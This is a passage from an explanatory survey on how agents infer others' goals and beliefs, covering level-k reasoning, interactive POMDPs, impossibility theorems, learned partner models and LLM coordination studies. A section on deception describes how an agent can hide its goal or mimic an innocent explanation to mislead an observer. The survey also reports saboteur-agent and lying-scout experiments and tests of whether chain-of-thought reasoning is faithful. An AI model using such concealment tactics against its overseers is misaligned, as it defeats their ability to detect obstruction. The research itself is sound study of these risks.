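| 1 | B | A partner of depth 0 would switch | A |
| 2 | A | A partner of depth 1 would stay | B |

Two agents of depth 0 both switch to B, then back to A, and never score. Two agents of depth 1 each wait for the other to switch. An agent of depth 0 and one of depth 1 coordinate immediately and continue to coordinate.

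Mu and colleagues tested such agents using the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 30 runs for each pairing. The game lasted 15 rounds, so the best possible score was 75, and every run began from a failed round. Another task was a narrow grid in which one agent had to step away from its goal to let the other pass. In a third, based on the video game Overcooked, the agents cooked and delivered onion soup. A failed run counted as taking the maximum number of steps.

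| Depths of the two agents | Points in the A-or-B game | Steps in the narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Agents did well when their reasoning depths differed by exactly one. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 therefore helps an agent whose partner has depth 1 but ruins its coordination with a partner of depth 0. Earlier researchers had blamed the poor results of deeper reasoning on the limits of language models or on overthinking. This finding suggests that the difference in depth between the two agents matters too.

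Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It runs three imaginary partners, of depths 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each fails to predict the real partner. One version always uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest errors. The other picks an imaginary partner at random, with each one's weight shrinking after each of its errors. In the A-or-B game, both versions scored at least 70 on average against every partner of fixed depth.

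When two copies of an adaptive agent played each other in a game that rewards only different choices, the version that relies on the best predictor scored 0 and the randomising version scored 68.2. Identical agents in identical positions always make the same choice unless something random makes them differ.

Depth mattered less when the agents had three options and the language model's output was more random. A pair with depths 0 and 2 then scored 64.2, while a pair with depths 1 and 2 scored 46.5. The original tasks were also unusually demanding, because they were symmetrical and often had only one good response to the partner's move.

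### Beliefs about beliefs

In the A-or-B game, both agents know the same things. When agents know different things, an observer needs to represent what the other agent believes. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, Alice owns a business, and Bob, the only employee, is ill. Alice values an open office at 150, an open office plus a holiday at 210, and a holiday with the office closed at 50. Going on holiday costs 30, and the office stays open in Alice's absence only if Bob recovers. Antibiotics cost 20 and would cure Bob. A homeopathic remedy costs 10 and wouldn't work, but Bob believes it would.

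If Alice predicts Bob's choice from her own beliefs, she expects him to take the antibiotics, so she goes on holiday for an expected payoff of 180. Bob takes the cheaper remedy, the office closes, and Alice gets 20. If she had predicted his choice from his beliefs, she would have stayed and got 150.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents a general method for this kind of reasoning, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates them after every observation, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the agent assigns a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a model of the other agent.

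These models can be subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model only predicts actions. It might assign equal probability to every action, or assume that the agent acts with fixed but unknown frequencies. An intentional model gives the other agent beliefs and preferences and assumes that it acts rationally on them. In the codebase, the unaware script is a subintentional model. A frequency count might predict that B reverts 60% of edits, and that prediction would stay the same after someone told B that the release was cancelled. An intentional model can predict that B will stop reverting edits if B believes the message and only wanted to protect the release.

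After each turn, the observer updates its beliefs as follows:

1. For each combination of a world state and a model, it works out what the other agent would have done.
2. It works out how both agents' actions would have changed the world, and how likely its own observation would then be.
3. It considers what the other agent might have observed, and updates that agent's beliefs inside the model.

An ordinary POMDP has no equivalent of the last step. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate why it matters with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100 for opening its door. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and a listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 on average, so a lone agent listens again. After a second growl from the left, the agent is 97%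 sure the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 on average.

In the two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random side whenever either agent opens a door. If the other agent opened one between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the observer is only 85% sure. An ordinary POMDP would treat the other agent as noise, for example as a constant 20% chance that a door opens. An observer that models the other agent's beliefs can predict more accurately whether a door was opened. If it thinks the other agent has heard only one growl, it can infer that the other agent is still listening, so it can use both of the growls it heard itself to locate the tiger.

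The other agent may have beliefs about the observer, so beliefs about beliefs could nest forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models, and so on. A level-2 agent can assign probabilities to both level-0 and level-1 models of the other agent, so it doesn't have to assume one depth as Mu and colleagues' fixed agents do. It could still fail to predict an agent more sophisticated than any it models.

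Nested modelling takes a lot of computation. With M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and level 3, and each can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to track beliefs by following a random sample of them at each level, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible plans the agent has to compare.

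Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a cheaper special case. The observer assumes that the probability of the other agent reasoning at level k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, a Poisson distribution with average level λ. It starts with an estimate of λ equal to a/b. After m rounds in which the other agent played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the estimate becomes:

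λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

At level 0 an agent acts at random or follows a simple rule. Higher levels can respond either to the level just below or to a mixture of all lower levels. If they respond only to the level just below, the observer works out each level's strategy once. The mixture is more realistic, but its proportions change with λ, so the observer has to recalculate the strategies after every update and needs an approximation to keep the calculation manageable.

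Zhu and colleagues report no experiments. Their update assumes the observer can tell which level the other agent played at, but in the A-or-B game it often can't, because agents at levels 0 and 2 make the same choices. With a = b = 2, the estimate after four such rounds is 0.33 if the observer records them as level 0 and 1.67 if it records them as level 2.

### When rational agents can't predict each other

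More computing power wouldn't remove every obstacle. Suppose B still checks one of two files each hour. The observer gains 5 hours if its edit to the configuration file survives, or 4 hours if its edit to the test file does, and B loses whatever the observer gains. B wants to check the file the observer edits, and the observer wants to avoid that. Game theorists call this kind of game "matching pennies".

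Suppose each agent believes that the other picks a file at random every hour, with fixed but unknown odds. If the observer estimates that B checks the configuration file 60% of the time, editing the test file is worth 2.4 hours and editing the configuration file is worth 2, so the observer edits the test file every time until its estimate changes. B's belief about the observer is therefore false, because the observer isn't picking at random with fixed odds. The observer's belief about B is false for the same reason.

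Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that this problem is common when two players repeat a game forever. In many games, no beliefs satisfy all three of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies that the other considers possible, each learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Diversity:** if a player considers a strategy possible, it also considers simple variations possible, such as the same strategy with the actions relabelled, and the two players consider similar ranges of strategies.
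- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or something very close to one, among the strategies that the other considers possible.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic strategy the observer might follow, B has a twin strategy that always checks the file the observer is about to edit. The twin is a simple variation on the observer's own strategy, so by diversity the observer considers it possible. By learnability, the observer would come to predict the twin if B used it. But then the observer would see that its strategy was failing and want to change it. Every strategy that B expects from the observer has such a twin, so none of them is a best response in every situation the observer considers possible. Nachbar extends the argument to players that randomise.

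The theorem applies when neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does, and both players care little enough about the future. It applies however much they care about the future if the most each player can guarantee itself with a single fixed action is less than it could earn by responding to an opponent that is trying to minimize its payoff. In the file-checking game, a fixed action guarantees the observer nothing, while a good response to such an opponent earns it about 2.2 hours.

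Nachbar's result allows for players with narrow or lopsided beliefs that happen to work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtain a result that requires uncertainty about payoffs but holds whatever the players believe and however they learn from each other's actions.

The argument is simplest for agents that think only one hour ahead. If the observer is certain to edit a particular file and B predicts this, B will check that file. If the observer predicts B's check, it will edit the other file. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random. But a rational agent randomises only when it values its options exactly equally. The observer does so only if it predicts that B will check the configuration file with probability exactly 5/9. Even at 0.55, it would prefer to edit the configuration file every time.

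At any given hour, only finitely many histories are possible, so there are only finitely many predictions the observer could have made. If the observer's payoffs are drawn from a continuous range instead of being exactly 5 and 4, the chance that any of these predictions makes it indifferent is zero. The same is true of B.

Foster and Young extend the proof to agents that care about the future. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player knows only its own payoffs, is perfectly rational, and learns only from the actions it sees. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Substantial prediction errors occur in a positive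 fraction of all rounds.

### What the impossibility results leave possible

An outsider may still find regularities. Foster and Young point out that if each player responds to how often the other has made each move in the past, average play in games like matching pennies approaches the equilibrium, even though neither player predicts the other's next move well. A third agent reading the log could learn that B checks the configuration file about 5/9 of the time without being able to predict B's next move.

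Prediction is also easier in games with less conflict. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that an evil twin often hurts itself too. In a game where both players want to choose differently, a twin that always copies the other player gets nothing. A player that expects its opponent to be rational doesn't need to learn to predict such a twin. Norman shows that beliefs can then be consistent and accurate in many coordination games, although the problem remains in matching pennies. The pub example has the same structure as matching pennies, but the codebase may not. If B only wants the release to work, B and the observer can settle into a pattern that suits both.

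In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe a set of strategies for which good prediction and best responses are compatible. The set contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. They use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

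This avoids Nachbar's theorem because some of the set's randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the set. It avoids Foster and Young's theorem because the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can adjust predictions until two actions are worth exactly the same. All the players have to share one oracle. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as desired, but can't calculate how close the approximation is.

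Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are identical copies, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. Whether this is rational is disputed, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

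Foster and Young's theorem also assumes that the agents learn only from observed actions, so it would not apply to an observer that could inspect B's decision mechanism.

### Deception as an attack on the inference

An agent that knows how the observer infers goals can mislead it by choosing actions that would be equally sensible for a different goal.

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) study an agent that wants to reach a destination without revealing it too early. They distinguish hiding the real goal from pointing to a false one. They also measure how far along a path the agent gets before the real goal becomes the observer's best guess.

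An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid seven squares wide and six high. It can move up, down, left or right. Its goal is the top left corner, but the observer thinks the top right corner is just as likely. Both are eight moves from the start. The observer gives each goal a weight of exp(−extra moves), where "extra moves" is the number of moves the path so far adds to the shortest route to that goal.

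| Route to the top left corner | Total moves | Probability of left after 1 move | After 5 moves | After 7 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: 3 left, 5 up | 8 | 0.88 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Hiding: 5 up, 3 left | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Decoy: 1 right, 5 up, 4 left | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The hiding route keeps the two goals equally likely for five of its eight moves without adding any moves, because going up brings the agent closer to both corners. The decoy route is two moves longer and makes the wrong corner look more likely for the first six moves.

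The observer may still be able to detect the deception by checking how improbable the path was under every goal, which is also the warning sign of a missing explanation. After seven moves on the decoy route, the agent is in the middle of the top row, which it could have reached in five. The wasted moves count equally against both goals, so the probabilities are back at 0.50 each and don't show that the route was a poor way to reach either corner.

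The hiding route wastes no moves, so the observer has to consider how often an honest agent would choose it. There are 56 shortest routes to each corner, and only one starts with five moves up. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% probability that the agent always hides its goal this way, and assumes that an honest agent picks evenly among the shortest routes. Seeing five moves up then raises the probability of hiding to 75%. But if honest agents prefer routes with a single turn, half of them would start this way, and the probability rises only to about 10%. Even an observer that is sure the agent is hiding its goal doesn't know which corner it is heading for.

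An obstructive B can hide in a similar way by reverting 60% of the observer's edits, as an agent with conflicting instructions would, instead of 90%. It then makes a third fewer reverts, but an observer that hasn't considered this possibility will become confident that B has conflicting instructions. If the observer has considered it, reverts no longer distinguish the two explanations, and their odds stay at the prior of 1 to 6.

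Costly actions can still be informative if they cost a deceiver more than the deceiver would gain. In the job market described earlier, a job is worth 5 and a degree costs a lazy worker 2. If the firm hires every graduate and four fifths of non-graduates, a degree adds only 1 to a worker's expected payoff, so lazy workers don't get one. If the firm hires only three fifths of non-graduates, a degree adds 2, which covers its cost to a lazy worker. Lazy workers may then get degrees too, so a degree may no longer be evidence that a worker isn't lazy.

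In the codebase, an obstructive B would give up almost nothing by sending a friendly message. If B spends a day moving the observer's settings to a file that the release process never touches, that is stronger evidence that B is not obstructive, because an obstructive B would be giving up its main way of interfering. The observer should check that this is really a sacrifice, since B might have found an easier way to interfere.

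Behaviour that B doesn't expect anyone to see can also be informative, because B has no reason to disguise it. Suppose the server keeps an access log that B doesn't know about, and the log shows that B opened the observer's private backup folder. The observer thinks an obstructive agent would do this with probability 0.5 and an agent with conflicting instructions with probability 0.02. With prior odds of 1 to 6, the probability of obstruction rises from 0.14 to 0.81.

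A log that shows nothing suspicious counts in B's favour only if B doesn't know about the log. If the observer later learns that B knew all along, that undercuts the reassurance it took from the log. The record of B's intention should therefore include whether B expected the observer to see each piece of evidence.

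## How learned models and language models infer intentions

So far, somebody has had to list the possible explanations of B's behaviour and say how likely each one makes a revert. An observer can instead learn to predict an agent's behaviour from records of many other agents, or ask a language model, which has learned a lot about people and programs from its training text. Both approaches save this work, but they make the observer's assumptions harder to see.

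### Learning from many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of agents it had not encountered before. The agents moved around small grids containing walls and objects. In each round of training, ToMnet received some past episodes of one agent and predicted what that agent would do in a new one. For the basic task, the labels were the agent's next actions. ToMnet had no built-in assumption that agents have goals or plan sensibly.

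ToMnet consists of three networks trained together:

1. The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total, called the character embedding, summarises what kind of agent this is.
2. The mental-state net summarises the current episode so far, using the character embedding.
3. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current situation. It outputs a probability for each next action and for each object the agent might take.

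Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the embedding to a posterior and the trained weights to a prior, because the weights capture what the training agents had in common. Their simplest experiment shows why, using agents that each had fixed probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. In some populations, agents nearly always repeated a favourite action, while in others they behaved much more randomly. If an agent has taken the same action all n times, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (α + n)/(5α + n) that it will do so again, where α is higher for more random populations.

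| Population | Before any observation | After one action | After the same action five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong habits (α = 0.01) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| More random (α = 3) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

ToMnet learned to approximate these predictions from examples alone. When the researchers tested it on a population different from its training population, it made the errors of a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior. In the codebase, an observer trained on teams where nobody had sabotaged anything might give obstruction a prior close to zero, and nobody could find that number by reading the network's weights.

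ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in the basket. In ToMnet's version, the agents were trained networks that could see only part of the grid, and ToMnet learned from their behaviour that they could act on outdated information. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained it to predict the agents' beliefs explicitly.

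Because the character embedding is a sum, an observer that stores each episode's contribution can remove any episode's effect exactly. If failed tests turn out to have caused Monday's revert, the observer can subtract that episode's contribution. But no part of the embedding represents "B wants to obstruct me", so the observer can't withdraw that conclusion directly. The sum is also the same whatever order the episodes came in, so the embedding doesn't record whether an agent used to behave differently.

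### Predicting desires and beliefs separately

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose intermediate estimates a person can read and change. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place, which places they believe are open, and where they are going. The simulator supplies the correct answers to all three during training.

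To estimate beliefs, the network compares ten of the pedestrian's earlier walks with five recent ones. A pedestrian who has stopped visiting a café may think it has closed. The network then predicts the destination using only the current path and its estimates of the pedestrian's desires and beliefs. The table shows how often several methods predicted the right destination for pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs absent from training.

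| Method | Half the path visible | Whole path visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most visited place | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network using the current path | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Network using earlier walks too | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| Same, also trained to estimate desires and beliefs | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Network that predicts through desires and beliefs | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Inverse planning | 34.0% | 94.4% |

Inverse planning used the accurate assumption that the pedestrians walk close to the shortest route, which helped it greatly once the whole path was visible. At the halfway point, the structured network did as well as inverse planning without using that assumption.

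The network's estimates of belief were poor, though. They were right for 76.1% of places, but at most five of the 24 places were ever "closed", so answering "open" every time would have been right for at least 79%. The network did identify some of the false beliefs, all of which would be missed by always answering "open".

Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates halfway along the path. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a preference for one kind of place raised the predicted probability of going there by 0.34 on average. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as "believed closed" lowered its probability by only 0.015, or 0.024 for pedestrians who were new to the network. A version that didn't estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well. An observer could therefore withdraw a belief it had attributed to someone without changing its prediction much. The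 network estimates beliefs only once per episode, so it wouldn't revise them on its own.

Real-world data doesn't record what each pedestrian believes, so Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as people changing their route only after a public announcement that a station has closed.

### Learning which predictions are useful

A model of an opponent can predict whatever helps the observer play well, without describing the opponent's desires or beliefs. A rock-paper-scissors player needs to predict the opponent's next move, while a chess player also needs to know where the game is heading. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) therefore let the observer learn what to predict. Their system, MIX, has four networks, which learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent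 can currently see, a future state of the game, and the observer's own future rewards. Another layer learns to weight their outputs so that the observer scores well.

The labels come from recorded training games, in which the researchers have access to the opponent's view. After training, the observer uses only what it sees and its own last action.

The researchers tested MIX on a three-card poker game, a chase, a foraging game and a football scenario with six opponents. It matched or beat three earlier methods in most settings, including most of those with unfamiliar opponents. One earlier method did about as well at poker, and another did slightly better in one version of foraging. The most useful prediction varied by game. Predictions of future rewards had the most influence in two of the four games, but in poker, where the opponent's hidden card matters most, predictions of the opponent's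 view and of future states had more influence. A simple classifier also identified the opponent from MIX's internal summary far more often than chance.

MIX in effect treats an opponent's intention as any information about the opponent that helps the observer score. That is enough for winning games but not for deciding whether to report B for sabotage. A network trained to predict the observer's rewards may not distinguish an obstructive B from a B with conflicting instructions if both create the same amount of work for the observer.

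### Choosing a specialist for each partner

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study agents that must cooperate with a stranger without practising together. The usual method trains one agent with a varied pool of partners, but that agent often settles on a compromise that suits nobody particularly well. Ni and colleagues train several specialists instead, using the cooking game Overcooked:

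1. They train ten pairs of agents with different quirks in their rewards.
2. They group pairs that can swap partners without losing much. If two pairs score 100 each, and the two mixed pairs score 60 and 80, their similarity is 140/200, or 0.7.
3. For each group they train a specialist partner and a network that predicts the group's intentions. They also train a general network on all the groups.
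4. With a stranger, the agent compares each group's predictions with the general network's predictions over the episode so far, and uses the specialist for the closest group.

The networks predict 44 intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the labels come from the game. This method matched or beat the single compromise agent in six of seven layouts when both players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest layout, its advantage grew as the researchers enlarged the pool of training partners from 5 to 75.

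The intention labels contributed little. Average scores were similar with 11 or 6 broader intentions, or with just the six basic actions, although the most detailed list did best. Grouping the partners and switching between specialists each contributed more.

The agent can revise its choice as the stranger keeps playing. But it always picks the closest group, however badly that group fits, so it cannot conclude that the stranger belongs to none of them.

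### Two ways to use a language model

The simplest way to use a language model is to show it the log and ask what B wants. The model may answer, with a plausible reason, that B is trying to obstruct the observer. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that such explanations can have little to do with how the model reached its answer. If so, refuting the stated reason may not change the answer.

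AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a case like this from an experiment in which language-model agents could be secret saboteurs. On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 rather quiet, which made the other agents suspicious. The technical problems were an undercutting defeater for this suspicion, since they explained the silence whatever GPT-5 intended. But by the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 was looking for new grounds, and it was so sure GPT-5 was a saboteur that it "found" the word "EGG" in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written.

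Alternatively, the language model can propose several explanations and judge how well each predicts the observed actions, while a separate procedure weighs them. Two systems from 2025 work roughly like this. Thought-tracing keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language and reweights them as the agent acts. AutoToM has the language model propose a Bayesian model of the agent, and adds to that model if the answer remains too uncertain.

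In the codebase, the language model might suggest the same three explanations as before, along with their priors and likelihoods. The observer could then recalculate if it learned that failed tests had caused one of the reverts. But the result depends on how accurate the model's estimates are. If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6 to an agent with conflicting instructions reverting an edit, the probability of obstruction after three reverts would be 0.14 instead of 0.35. This mistake is visible, so someone who knows how often such agents revert edits can correct it.

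### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Early tests of language models used questions about stories such as Sally and Anne's. In 2023, separate studies by Kosinski and by Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on them, but other researchers got contradictory results. *ToMBench* (2024) describes the suspicion that the models were like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A model could answer correctly by picking up on the wording of a familiar puzzle, without tracking what anyone believes.

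Riemer and colleagues object to these tests even when the answers are sound. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They measure literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions are from what its partner does, and functional theory of mind by regret, the total gap over all rounds between the agent's reward and the reward from the best possible response. Tests designed for humans measure only prediction, because we assume that a person who can predict someone will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume this of a language model.

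The researchers demonstrated the difference with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent made the same move for 100 rounds. Each win added 1 point and each loss subtracted 1. The researchers asked each language model to predict the opponent's move and, separately, to play. They compared the models with a simple program that learns by trial and error and predicts by counting past moves.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
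| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 1 per round, so LLAMA-2 70B did only slightly better than if it had learned nothing. Playing all three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but a poor one against an opponent that always plays rock.

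These models are long out of date, but *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a more recent one. The paper tests agents in cooking games with partners that prefer particular jobs, such as chopping or washing up. In ProAgent, an earlier system, a language model reasons about its teammate's intentions while planning but doesn't revise a running estimate of them. Goel and colleagues' own agent keeps a probability for each skill the partner might be carrying out.

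The agent estimates the likelihoods from what it would do itself if it were carrying out each skill in the partner's place, as simulation theory suggests people do. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule over a recent stretch of play. Its prior is based on how many times the partner seems to have completed each skill earlier, with one added to each count so that no skill starts at zero.

Before each update, the agent checks how likely the partner's latest actions were under its previous best guess. If they were very unlikely, it stops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan. The agent replans this way only if the guess had been stable and confident and the agent hasn't just replanned.

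The order matters because an observer that updates its beliefs first can miss that something surprising happened. Suppose its best guess is that B is an unaware script, and B then reverts three edits in a row. The reverts had a probability of only 0.027 under that guess. If the observer updated first, its best guess might then be obstruction, under which the reverts had a probability of 0.729.

The table compares the agents in an open kitchen and in one where neither player can finish a dish alone. Both agents used the language model GPT-4o.

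| Measure | Open kitchen, ProAgent | Open kitchen, Bayesian agent | Divided kitchen, ProAgent | Divided kitchen, Bayesian agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the partner's skill | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Was right about the partner but did an unsuitable job | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Did the same job as the partner | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Switched to a suitable job within three steps of a surprise | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

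The two agents inferred what the partner was doing equally well, but the Bayesian agent did better because it acted on its inferences. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, an agent that didn't use the probabilities scored 1,080 on average. Giving the language model the probabilities in its prompt raised the average to 1,190, while using them only to interrupt outdated plans raised it to 1,405. Doing both raised it to 1,533. The standard deviations were above 400, so the exact differences are uncertain.

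Replanning more often also worked. Agents that replanned every ten steps, after certain events, or whenever another language model recommended it scored between 1,480 and 1,510 with the same partners. They replanned 43, 169 and 119 times per episode, respectively, while the Bayesian agent replanned only twice.

Goel and colleagues also tested Hypothetical Minds, in which the language model writes and refines its own hypotheses about the partner. It beat ProAgent in some settings and lost to it in others, so proposing hypotheses wasn't enough by itself. The Bayesian agent usually beat both, although with GPT-4o it scored below both in one of the nine settings. Reinforcement-learning agents trained for these games did better in most settings, and in the divided kitchen all the language-model agents scored close to zero. A low score can therefore come from poor planning or from failing to use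 what the agent knows about its partner.

The Bayesian agent can revise its belief about which skill its partner is using within a few steps, but it can only choose from a list of skills the researchers wrote. If the partner did something not on the list, the agent would keep mispredicting the partner's actions.

### Tests built from real failures

Cooking games are much simpler than most work that agents share. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to build a test from cases where real teams of language-model agents had failed. They started with a public collection of 1,642 records in which researchers had already labelled the failures, and looked at the failures labelled as misalignment between agents. To be usable, a record had to show that one agent had an identifiable role, knowledge, belief or intention, and that another acted without taking it into account. It also needed enough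 evidence to identify a better action and support a clear question and answer.

In one usable case, an agent needed an access token for a music service, but the supervising agent acted as if it needed the account password. The test is to identify what the agent needs and what the supervisor should provide.

Only 39 of the 242 coded records met all four conditions, and 36 of those came from one software-writing framework, MetaGPT. The 242 exclude another 258 records in which an agent worked with a program that only ran code. Such a program, much like the script in the codebase, has no beliefs to track. The low yield suggests that many coordination failures aren't simply cases of one agent misjudging what another knows or wants. The sorting seems reasonably reliable, since two people agreed on 17 of 18 trial records.

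Ishfaq and Melo then used the 39 questions to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The trained and untrained versions each got 2 of 28 test questions right. Training had changed the model's weights by at most seven millionths, too little to affect any answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether such questions can improve an agent. Ishfaq and Melo also note that the training and test questions came from different sources.

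Another limit is the scoring method, which measured how many words matched the correct answer in the same order. If the correct answer is "the agent needs a token, not a password", then "the agent needs a password, not a token" has six of its eight words in matching order and scores 0.75. The pass mark was 0.4, so this answer would pass even though it says the opposite.

### Discovering a liar without a warning

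A model answering a test question can tell from the question that somebody's beliefs or intentions are in doubt, but an agent at work often gets no such hint. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment, published in August, on whether Claude models notice a liar without being prompted to look for one.

A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which road to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report, but nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

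Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. The first averages all the scouts' reports. The second drops a scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify that scout as the liar. Suppose two scouts say that the north road takes 20 minutes, the liar says 50, and the south road takes 25. The first policy averages the reports for the north road to 30 minutes and wrongly chooses the south road. The second can identify the liar and choose the north road.

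As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85. Across the tasks, newer models closed more of the gap between the trusting policy and perfect detection. However, the scouts followed a script, so unlike the deceptive agents in the previous section, they did not adapt to avoid being caught.

Once the listener detects the lying scout, it also has less reason to trust every earlier report from that scout, including those that nothing contradicted, so it needs a record of which scout told it what.

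More suspicion isn't always better. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. To succeed, agents had to share what only they knew and believe a colleague whose information contradicted the consensus. A listener that had learned to dismiss any scout who disagreed with two others could easily have ignored that colleague.

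## How to inspect a decision mechanism, and what inspection leaves uncertain

An observer that can look inside B can learn about actions B hasn't taken yet, because it sees the mechanism variable as well as the reverts it causes. The table lists the main forms of access, from weakest to strongest.

| What the observer can see | What it learns | What it still has to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A declared plan | What B reports that it will do | Whether the plan guides B's actions |
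| Written reasoning | Text that B's language model produced before acting | Whether the text includes what drove the decision |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside B's network as it handles a particular edit | What those numbers represent |
| Trained parameters | The weights that determine the network's response to any input | How B will learn from what happens next |
| Full source code, with any parameters it uses | Every step B carries out, including how it learns | Whether this is the code that runs, and what it does on inputs nobody has checked |

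### Declared plans and written reasoning

Suppose that each morning B posts a list of the files it will restore. The observer can check the list against the day's log, so the list is more useful than a general assurance of goodwill. But, like a message attached to a revert, it doesn't show why B restores those files.

If B runs on a language model, it may also write out its reasoning before it acts, which is called a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the decision. Researchers often test this by planting a factor. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

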